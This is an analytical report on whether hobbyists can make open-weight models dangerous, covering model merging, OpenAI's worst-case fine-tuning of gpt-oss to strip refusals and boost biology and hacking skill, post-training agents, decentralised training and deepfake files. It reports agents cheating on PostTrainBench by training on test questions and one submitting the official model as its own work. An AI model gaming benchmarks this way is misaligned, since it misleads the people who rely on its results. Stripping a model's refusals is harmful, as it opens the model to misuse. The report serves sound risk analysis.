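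The best public versions beat the official ones. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, improved most, with its maths score rising from 40.6 to 80.7. Its developer had evidently left much more room for improvement than Alibaba had with Qwen 2.5. The larger Qwen model gained only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance when picking the top scorer out of 650. The best Llama version scored 96.0 in maths, against 83.2 for the official one, and that gain is harder to attribute to chance. But the questions came from a well-known public test, so its makers may have trained on very similar ones.

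Merging combines the weights of several models derived from the same original model. The simplest method takes the difference between each fine-tuned model's weights and the original's, combines those differences, and adds the result to the original. This needs no training and little hardware, so it suits hobbyists.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 public fine-tunes of each and 16 standard tests. On average, only 25% of the individual fine-tunes beat the model they came from, and the typical one scored 1.1 points lower. Merging all 12 with the simplest method improved on the starting model in all four cases, but by only about one point on average. Some more sophisticated methods made the models worse, in one case by more than five points.

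Hitit and colleagues also report that merges often beat the best single fine-tune. This result is unreliable because, in their own figures, 75% of one Qwen model's fine-tunes score above the supposed best one.

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), which covers models of up to 64 billion parameters, reports that larger models were consistently easier to merge. Leading developers now use a related method, according to Lambert (2026) in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. They train many specialist models and then have a single final model learn from all of them. A company can design its specialists to be combined, whereas a hobbyist has to use whatever models other people have uploaded.

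None of this helps much in judging a model advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity". That label is only marketing until somebody tests the model against its original. Model authors often exaggerate even claims that are easy to check. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested 500 models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive or negative, and found that about 88% of the model authors had overstated their models' performance. Hacking ability is much harder to measure, so claims about it are probably no more reliable. Labels also miss good models, since more than 90% of the top performers that Kahana and colleagues found had no documentation of what they were good at.

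### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best evidence of what a determined effort at further training can add to a model's capabilities comes from OpenAI, which tried to make its own open-weight model dangerous before releasing it. OpenAI published this test, although Adam Hadley said he knew of no major developer that had done so.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own training software to alter a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They did not release the altered models.

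The researchers first used a further round of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell close to zero, and the model's scores on general tests were largely preserved. The researchers then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

For biology, they trained the model to browse the web as it worked, using a mix of public, private and artificially generated material. Some of this material targeted the model's weakest skill, spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. They ran four tests themselves and four more with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

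The original model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The altered model scored above 20%, the approximate expert score, but much of that gain came from its willingness to answer. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though it had been trained specifically for that task.

The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It was generally the most capable open-weight model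 in the comparison, but on some tests its lead was within the margin of error.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. The specialist training, which was the most expensive part for anyone outside a laboratory to copy, therefore seems to have added little.

The researchers also looked at whether the model lacked biological knowledge that an attacker could restore. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before pretraining gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that cut. The researchers think this may mean attackers would gain little by adding more biology text. However, halving the data is a weak test of that idea, and they list further pretraining among the things that might have raised the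 scores.

### Why hacking hardly improved

To improve gpt-oss's hacking, the researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions and gave it a practice computer with standard security software. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The trained model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 did better than both. No model ever succeeded without hints on five simulated networks that required a chain of steps.

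The original model had never refused any of these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The browser didn't help much either. The trained model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and it found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, or abandoning a promising approach too early, and had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks, and training it on a few hundred more puzzles did not fix the weaknesses that remained.

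The researchers also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal forerunner of o3, but this gave no improvement. Having the model choose the best of several possible next steps improved its performance only slightly. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points.

Trying the same puzzle many times was more promising. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. But attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way, so the researchers replaced k with k^α to allow for this and fitted the formula to their results. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. Somebody searching public code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but somebody trying to stay unnoticed inside another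 organisation's network could not.

### Is this an upper bound?

Hobbyists have fewer advantages than OpenAI did. The researchers had the software that trains OpenAI's leading models, private data built with biology experts, and stronger models to help prepare the material. Even so, they improved the model only modestly in biology and hardly at all in hacking. A hobbyist using the same methods on gpt-oss in 2025 would almost certainly have achieved less.

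It was not a true upper bound, because the training sets were small and the surrounding software was simple. The hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, the most important kind. Researchers have since improved open-weight models' performance on hazardous tasks through further training.

OpenAI also had an interest in the answer, since the study contributed to its decision to release the model. However, the researchers made a favorable result harder to get by giving extra training to gpt-oss but not to the rival open-weight models. This should have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

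Z.ai's later training nearly tripled GLM's score on CAISI's exploit-building test, so further training can add a great deal of hacking ability, at least when a full-scale AI company does it. OpenAI's hacking result shows only that 264 puzzles and a good training system were not enough for one particular model.

Newer models also give an attacker a better starting point. gpt-oss failed mostly because it was bad at long tasks in general. GLM-5.3 can already complete some simulated attacks as released, and stronger models have followed. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) puts GLM-5.3 perhaps in the low 30s on a widely used index of general ability, Amazon's Ergo at 38, and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s. Specialist training might work better on such models than it did on gpt-oss, because fewer basic mistakes would get in the way. The o3 comparison from 2025 is of little use in judging them.

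Wallace and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warned that a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level of risk even if each added only a little, so developers should consider the total risk as well as the increase from each release.

### What the training would cost

Reinforcement learning has become very expensive. Lambert's talk cites an estimate that training after pretraining, mostly reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. Lambert thinks full training of this kind is rapidly moving out of reach for people outside the biggest companies, much as pretraining had by early 2023.

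One reason is that a model has to attempt the practice tasks many times, and the tasks have become long. In one Microsoft training run that Lambert describes, the median attempt at a software-engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 steps. Hacking a real system is similar work, so training a model to do it this way would probably be about as slow.

OpenRSI, a project that tests how well AI systems can develop other models, lists one reinforcement-learning run on a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model at 20,864 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2.50 to $3 an hour, the run would cost roughly $52,000 to $63,000, at least twelve times what Anthropic's researchers spent abliterating GLM-5.3. A determined group could raise the money for one run, but it would also have to pay for failed runs, and GLM-5.3 is probably several times larger than that Qwen model.

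Training on a stronger model's answers, or distillation, is much cheaper. Hobbyists have done it since the early open chat models, which were trained on ChatGPT's answers. It works well when the model being trained is much weaker than the one providing the answers, so a hobbyist can use Kimi K3.1 Pro to improve a model that fits on a home computer. This brings existing capabilities to cheaper hardware but doesn't make the best open-weight model more capable.

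To raise a released model's capability, the hobbyist would need a closed model as the teacher, and the company that runs it could cut off access. The teacher may also need to be much more capable than the released model. OpenAI's researchers had unrestricted access to a forerunner of o3, but training gpt-oss on its solutions did not make gpt-oss better at hacking.

### Can AI agents supply the missing skill?

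Many hobbyists can run someone else's program but can't design a training run. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself, might design one for them. The standard test of this ability is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026).

The agent receives a pretrained model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and has to raise its score on one named test. It has ten hours, one H100 chip and internet access, but no starter code or training data. Four models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to tests where the developers' own training had produced smaller gains.

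In March the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the untouched models and 51.1 for the developers' official assistants. The gain over the untouched models overstates what the agents taught, because the score rose to 18.1 when Rank and colleagues gave the untouched models a few worked examples in the prompt. Pretrained models often contain the knowledge needed to answer but respond in the wrong format, and a little fine-tuning fixes that.

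The scores have since risen quickly. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports newer results, including those for its own system, which runs on the open-weight GLM-5.2.

| Test | Untouched model | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | Official assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 7.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |
| Sending correct commands to other software | 1.5 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
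| School maths | 20.4 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programming tasks | 12.8 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |

At first, the best system closed 36% of the gap between the untouched models and the official assistants. Eight months later, the best system closed 72%. The table doesn't include any of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so the best agents available now can probably do better. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes an effort to train models specifically for this work.

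But a hobbyist starts with the finished assistant, which anyone can download free, and the agent's version does worse than that assistant on most of these tests. It is clearly better only at sending commands to other software, and it can be built for that one test, while the official assistant has to do well at many tasks. A ten-hour run on one chip uses about one two-thousandth of the computing in OpenRSI's example.

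Some people may want only narrow success. Agents do best on tasks where a computer can check the result automatically. Much hacking fits this description, because a computer can test whether an exploit works. Biology fits it much less well, because finding out whether advice was good can take weeks in a laboratory. If agents do start to help hobbyists build dangerous models, they are more likely to do so first for hacking than for biology. PostTrainBench has no hacking test, so it doesn't show how close agents are to doing this.

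Hobbyists can afford to improve small models. In one example from Rank and colleagues, an agent raised a Google model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37% for $4.62 in fees and at most about $30 of chip time. Hobbyists can also use an open-weight agent instead of a closed one. With the same surrounding software, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.0, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 32.9.

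Agents also cheat. An automated judge flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs, mostly because the agent had trained on the test questions or close copies of them. Kimi K2.5 once submitted the developer's official assistant as its own work after its own attempts failed. The benchmark gives no credit for such runs, but a hobbyist without training experience might well not notice the cheating. They could then publish a model with an impressive score but no new ability, believing their description of it was accurate.

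### Better tools around the same model

Connecting a model to different software can improve its results as much as a good deal of training would, without changing its weights. On PostTrainBench, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose software for agents, and 39.0 with TrainExplorer. The older GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 with OpenAI's own software and 7.7 with a free alternative.

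TrainExplorer gives the model a searchable library of more than 300 research papers on training and makes it change only one thing at a time, so it can tell what worked. In a smaller trial with one Qwen model, removing the library cut the score from 37.8 to 32.5, and removing the one-change rule instead cut it to 34.2. Public papers evidently contain some of the expertise that hobbyists lack, and an agent can use it when the software presents it well.

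Tools don't help with every task. The browser that improved gpt-oss's biology answers did almost nothing for its hacking. Still, adding tools is probably the easiest way for hobbyists to make a model more capable. It takes programming skill, which many of them have, and the same software can work with later models. The security tools among the GitHub programs that 10a Labs counted are a likely place to look for such gains, but the survey didn't measure how well any of them work.

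Tools also work with the original model if it doesn't refuse the task. GLM-5.3 never refused in Irregular's scenarios, so better hacking tools would have helped the official release as much as an uncensored copy.

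## Could hobbyists train a dangerous model from scratch?

Further training and better tools both start from weights that a company has already paid to produce. To train a language model from scratch, a group would need a huge amount of computing power, text to train on, people who know how to run the training, money, and a way to make many people's machines work together. No volunteer group has publicly trained one that comes close to the models companies give away. Some of these obstacles are shrinking, but computing power is still the biggest.

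### A thousand gaming cards

For each token of training text, pretraining takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the weight changes. The total is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula includes only the parameters used to process each token.

Suppose 1,000 people each lend a gaming card that can perform 150 trillion operations a second. They keep going for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and get 30% of the cards' theoretical speed. Their total is

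1,000 × (1.5 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The table compares this with five models. Epoch AI estimated the figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of. The other figures come from the formula.

| Model | Computing (FLOP) | Multiple of the thousand cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 2 |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
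| DeepSeek-V3, the basis of DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,300 |

A thousand gamers could in principle have trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best model of 2020. Matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 1.3 million graphics cards. The largest runs of 2026 are probably even bigger, because the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The formula also leaves out everything after pretraining, which now takes most of the leading companies' training budgets.

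Marin is a useful comparison because its developers are trying to do everything in public, including the code, the data recipe and the training logs. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes how a non-profit was given the computing by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and one of the world's richest people, and his wife Lori. Pretraining was due to finish on December 1. All of the project's full-time engineers work for the non-profit. Marin is about as close as anyone outside a company has come to a leading model, and it relied on donated computing and a professional team.

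Money alone would not stop the thousand gamers. If they already owned suitable cards, their main expense would be electricity, about $160 each at 450 watts per card and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Buying the cards at $2,500 each would cost $2.5 million. Cruz's *Orion-100B* gives a mid-2026 rental price of $1.25 an hour for an A100, an older data-centre chip about twice as fast as the card in the example, so renting the same amount of computing would cost about $1.4 million. A rich enthusiast could pay that, but it covers only one attempt, with no failed runs or earlier experiments.

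### Why training needs fast connections

A thousand graphics cards in a thousand homes are much less useful for training than a thousand in one building. In the simplest form of large-scale training, every computer has a full copy of the model and calculates how its own share of the text would change the weights. The computers then average their changes, apply the average to every copy and start on the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips normally exchange updates several times a second, which is why companies connect them with special cables.

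Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, each exchange of data between computers would take about eight days. The model's training involved about 235,000 updates, each requiring an exchange, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

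The main remedy is to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each computer trains its own copy of the model for many steps before averaging its accumulated changes with the others'. The copies diverge in the meantime, but the developers found that performance fell only slightly with as many as 500 steps between exchanges.

In the DeepSeek example, that would still leave about 470 exchanges of eight days each, or more than ten years. The computers therefore also have to send less data each time. They can round the numbers heavily, or send only the largest changes and keep the rest for a later exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained with both methods, which together made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. The same reduction would cut the ten years to about four weeks. Nobody has shown that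 a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would learn well this way.

A full copy of a large model doesn't fit on a gaming card, and training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. Hobbyists could instead give each computer a few of the model's layers and pass the intermediate results from one computer to the next. Pluralis Research, a company that specialises in this, compresses those results about a hundredfold. Slow connections delay larger models less in this arrangement, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data each computer sends but quadruples the calculation it does between messages.

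These methods waste some of the computing. Epoch AI notes that going from one copy of the model to eight under DiLoCo has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If that pattern continued, a thousand copies would need nearly four times as much computing as one to get the same result, and the thousand gamers would effectively have about 10²³ FLOP. Splitting each copy across 50 cards would leave 20 copies, which would need less than twice as much computing as one. Both figures are extrapolations, and splitting copies across cards introduces other inefficiencies.

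Experts disagree about how far this can go. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, told Transformer that training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. But the Epoch AI analysis of December 2025 concludes that the known tricks could probably be combined to train much larger models, and that the harder problem is finding enough computers.

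Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many computers than pretraining. Each computer can attempt practice tasks separately and send back only its attempts, and it doesn't matter much if its copy of the model is slightly outdated. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way with more than 800 computers, but it started from QwQ-32B, a model Alibaba had already released. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also cites a later evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B.

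### The largest runs so far

Decentralised training grew fast up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the largest pretraining runs over the internet used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousand times less than the largest runs overall. They had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If that rate and the fivefold annual growth of leading models both continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

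Epoch AI doesn't expect this to happen, because somebody would have to supply the computers. It looked at two earlier projects to judge how many people might join. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate how proteins move, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. The computers that maintain Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that the rapid growth could last another three to six years.

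Folding@home is a better guide than Bitcoin to what hobbyists might do, because Bitcoin pays its participants. Even this comparison is generous. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training are very different kinds of work, so Folding@home's raw speed doesn't carry over directly to training.

Growth seems to have slowed in 2026. Had it continued at 20-fold a year, the largest run would have used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP by now. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March as the largest decentralised run to date, used about a twentieth of that. The table lists the main runs, with computing calculated from the formula except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured it directly.

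| Run | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Computing (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² |
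| Orion-100B (2026) | Macrocosmos | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

Companies organised all five. Kryś and colleagues estimated that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million in venture capital by mid-2025, including $50 million for Nous Research and $20 million for Prime Intellect.

Covenant-72B used slightly more computing than the thousand gaming cards would provide, but on very different hardware. Each contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) therefore gives the wrong impression when it describes the contributors as a few dozen anonymous people on home internet connections. Cruz puts the cost at about $50 an hour per contributor and concludes that almost no one could join. An average of 17 contributors took part at any time, so the run cost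 about $20,000 a day at that price. They also expected payment in cryptocurrency, so they were closer to contractors than volunteers.

The network was probably also smaller than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated its effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times less than a leading data centre's. But Lidin and colleagues report that each contributor processed about 12 million tokens every 21 minutes. For 17 contributors and a model with 72 billion parameters, that is about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, more than 4,000 times less than the data centre's speed.

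The same calculation casts doubt on a plan for a much larger model. BlockEden.xyz reported in April that the network intended to train one with a trillion parameters in roughly four weeks. At Covenant-72B's speed, a model that used all its parameters for each token could train on about 27 billion tokens in that time. Covenant-72B trained on 40 times as many tokens with a fourteenth of the parameters. The network would have had to grow enormously to produce a good model.

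Orion-100B was also less impressive than it sounds. Macrocosmos split the model across 48 A100 chips in five American data centres, trained it for about two days and stopped because of the cost. Cruz, who wrote the company's report, rightly calls the run a demonstration that the system works, but at 9,000 tokens a second, processing a trillion tokens would have taken three and a half years.

### How close Pluralis came to the gaming-card example

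Pluralis-8B is the best real test of the gaming-card idea. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 outside machines took part over 40 days, with about 60 connected at a time. More than half had an RTX 4090 or 5090, the top gaming cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued throughout. The model learned almost as well as one trained in a single cluster with the same methods.

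The network achieved 24% of its hardware's theoretical speed, so the 30% in the example is slightly optimistic. It did about a thirteenth as much computing as the thousand cards would.

Pluralis also probably supplied about half of the computing, judging by the speeds that Avraham and colleagues list. Its own machines handled the first and last parts of the model and some of the middle. The outside machines don't look much like ordinary gaming PCs. Each needed at least 80 GB of system memory, and the median had 504 GB, which suggests that many were rented servers or expensive workstations.

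Demand was higher than the run could handle. The system received 3.3 million requests to join, but nearly all were automatic retries from 612 internet addresses, 208 of which got in. Even if Pluralis had accepted everyone who applied over the five weeks, it might not have reached a thousand machines.

Pluralis's plans also make its networks less useful to people who want uncensored models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a design in which contributors train and run a model together, but none of them ever gets the full weights. That lets the network charge for access and share the income. But contributors could not run the model privately or abliterate it, so they would have less control over it than over a free copy of Qwen.

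Volunteers have trained models together, but the models were small. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a run in which volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to do what would have taken an eight-chip server over three months. A current community project, CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, has about 657 million parameters, and its published weights are random numbers from which volunteers can start training. By a common rule of thumb, a model of that size needs at least 20 training tokens per parameter. That requires about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one gaming card could provide in two weeks.

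### Data, skill and trust

Pretraining text is no longer much of an obstacle. Pluralis used FineWeb-Edu, a free collection of educational web pages totaling 1.3 trillion tokens, and most of Covenant-72B's text came from another public collection. Practice environments for hacking, like those Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, are harder to get, and a hobbyist group would have to build its own.

Skill is a bigger problem, although published code helps. Cruz describes how Macrocosmos, a full-time company, opened a 15-billion-parameter training run to the public in June 2025, only for it to collapse almost immediately under overload and deliberate attacks. The company switched to a model a tenth of the size and ran more than 700 experiments over the following months before attempting another large run. Prime Intellect, which had pioneered training over the internet, later trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralised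 setting.

Open participation also lets in people who want to ruin the model or get paid for work they haven't done. Covenant AI's system checked a sample of contributions by measuring whether each one improved the model's predictions, and dropped contributors who seemed to be copying others. Pluralis checked that every machine ran unmodified software and kept a central service that could refuse to renew a machine's access. Kryś and colleagues reserve the word "decentralised" for projects with no central coordinator, and point out that nobody had fully achieved this. A hobbyist group without a trusted organiser would be trying something harder than any of these companies has done.

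The organisers of a training network can also fall out. On April 10, 2026, a month after Covenant-72B came out, Covenant AI's founder quit the cryptocurrency network the project ran on. According to BlockEden.xyz, he sold about $10 million worth of its tokens and accused one of the network's founders of secretly controlling it. Other participants restarted the system from the public code. So a network like this can keep running after its founders leave, but the restarted version had not yet trained a comparable model.

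### Falling costs and a rising frontier

The computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time as researchers improve training methods and data selection, and chips also improve. Past studies of language models found that the amount needed falls roughly threefold a year. GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the trend holds, reaching the same ability in late 2026 should take about a fiftieth of that, which is what the thousand gaming cards provide.

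Covenant-72B did much worse than this arithmetic predicts. It used more computing than the thousand cards would, but it only roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which was already weaker than GPT-4 in 2023. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, but it is slightly behind on several other tests. It needed a little over half of Llama 2 70B's computing, a modest reduction after almost three years of progress. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls it a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024, but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

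Training over the internet probably explains some of this gap, but I expect the data and training methods matter more. Companies have the best of both, and most of Covenant-72B's training text was ordinary web pages. Hobbyists could narrow the gap by distilling a strong open-weight model, but they would then depend on companies again.

If the computing used to train leading models grows fivefold a year and each operation becomes three times as useful, their effective computing grows 15-fold a year. A group with a thousand cards gets only the threefold improvement, so its models improve every year but fall further behind. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

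Chips and memory are also scarce in 2026, which makes it harder for hobbyists to benefit from better hardware. Big companies can order years ahead and outbid everyone else. Kryś and colleagues note that very fast memory makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, and Pluralis requires contributors to have plenty of ordinary memory too. People who already own a good card are unaffected until they need a better one.

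### Fixed levels of danger and the race with defenders

Hobbyists are years behind the companies and falling further behind. This makes them very unlikely to train a dangerous model from scratch if a model is dangerous only while it is better than what defenders have. But if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, falling costs will eventually let a determined group train one, however far ahead the companies are by then.

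Hacking is mostly a race between attackers and defenders, because defenders can fix the flaws that a model exploits. By the time a volunteer network could train something like GLM-5.3 from scratch, defenders would have had better models for years. But an outdated model could still attack software that nobody updates, such as the software in old hospital equipment.

A model that could really guide a novice through making a known pathogen would still be dangerous five years later. Better models may help people develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, but these defences take far longer to reach everyone than a software update does. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to train such a model. Covenant-72B is weaker than OpenAI's altered gpt-oss, which still fell short of human experts at checking laboratory procedures. It would therefore be surprising if a thousand gaming cards were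 enough today, though less surprising in the 2030s.

### Narrow biological models

A group might need much less computing if it trained a model for a single task instead of a general assistant. The clearest examples are genomic models, which learn to predict DNA sequences instead of words. The largest version of Evo 2, one such model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA, which implies about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Open Athena reports that its own model, MarinDNA, is competitive with Evo 2 despite having only a billion parameters and using about 1,980 times less computing.

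That is about 10²¹ FLOP, which the thousand gaming cards could supply in seven hours. Computing power is hardly an obstacle to training models like this.

But MarinDNA matches Evo 2 only on certain tasks, such as identifying genetic variants likely to cause inherited disease. It processes 255 letters of DNA at a time, whereas Evo 2 can process a million. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the experiments that led to MarinDNA's efficient design. Designing a pathogen, let alone making one, takes far more than the ability to spot harmful mutations in people. A narrow model also can't explain its results to a novice or help when an experiment goes wrong, so it would mostly help someone who is already an expert.

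The saving is therefore real, but it matters most for skilled biologists, and few of the people who post uncensored chatbots have those skills. Such a model's risk also depends more on its training data than on its size, so limits on computing would do almost nothing to control it.

This approach is less suited to hacking. A hacking model has to understand code and documentation, use ordinary software and recover from its own mistakes over hours of work. A cheap model trained only on security material would probably struggle with such long tasks, as gpt-oss did.

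### Why train one when companies give them away?

The simplest reason to doubt that hobbyists will train a dangerous model from scratch is that they would gain little by it. The thousand-card run would cost over $1 million in rented hardware and, judging by Covenant-72B, would produce something like a good model from 2023. Anthropic's researchers abliterated GLM-5.3, a far more capable model, for about $4,400. Anyone who just wants to have a dangerous model will modify an existing one instead of training their own.

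People have other reasons to train from scratch. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024), who works at Pluralis, says he wants to create "an open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" rival to the big companies. He argues that this would guarantee access to pretrained models and stop a few firms from collecting most of the profits. He also thinks a network could eventually gather more computing power than any company and so produce the best models. He admits that Folding@home, a volunteer network, peaked at about a hundredth of the computing power Meta planned to buy in 2024 alone, so he puts more hope in paying people, as Bitcoin does. That may work, but a network that pays its contributors needs customers or investors, which makes it resemble an unusual kind of company.

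Hobbyists have little reason to train their own models only while companies keep releasing strong weights. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training could become especially important if companies stop. They might stop because governments make them, or because giving away an expensive model no longer makes commercial sense. But nearly all of them would have to stop, because one developer is enough to supply every hobbyist, and Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon all publish strong models.

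Even if every developer stopped releasing open-weight models tomorrow, hobbyists would not need to start from scratch, because they would still have GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nobody can take back. Improving those models would be much cheaper than pretraining a replacement, so for some years hobbyists would probably turn to further training and better tools. The best uncensored models would improve slowly while closed models moved ahead, which would give defenders a growing lead in hacking. A halt would do little about any danger from the released models that does not shrink as defenders' models improve.

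Training from scratch would become attractive only once the old weights were badly out of date. Matching the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 would take about seven times as much computing as Covenant-72B used. A network growing 20-fold a year would reach that level in eight months, and one growing fivefold would need a little over a year. It would still have to do the later training that gives recent models most of their skill at long tasks. That is feasible for a funded start-up or a non-profit with a generous donor, and Marin is already most of the way to the computing required. Groups like these have names, staff and bank accounts, so they would be much easier for a government to find than somebody who abliterates a model at home.

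## What harm has been traced to modified models?

Sexual deepfakes are the harm most clearly linked to models that hobbyists have modified. Uncensored chatbots are more loosely linked to crime. There is good evidence that people used AI in terrorist plots and in the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, but very little evidence about whether anyone had altered the models.

### Sexual deepfakes

An image model can't convincingly depict a person it saw few pictures of in training. A hobbyist can fix this by fine-tuning the model on photographs of that person. Unlike abliteration, this gives the model a new ability. The fine-tuning uses the same technique that Lermen and colleagues used on Llama 2-Chat, and it produces a small add-on file that other people load alongside the full model.

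In June 2026, one Hugging Face user was offering more than a dozen files for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. The targets also included sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. The filenames show that the files are meant for a model that people mainly use to generate pornography. None had an age check, and all broke Hugging Face's rule against sexual content made without consent.

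The link to harm rests on the files' obvious purpose, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason to combine a judge's likeness with a pornographic model. Transformer found tools but did not trace any images to them. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of Congress, spoke in 2024 about how seeing deepfake pornography of herself had affected her. Hugging Face hosts a file for making nude images of her, but there is no evidence that the images she saw came from it.

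*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how common these files are. It analysed the descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found nearly 35,000 that depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. These figures don't show how many images people made or how many were harmful, since one download can produce thousands of images or none, and some users presumably wanted harmless pictures of a favourite actor. The study also covers only public files, so it misses those shared in private groups.

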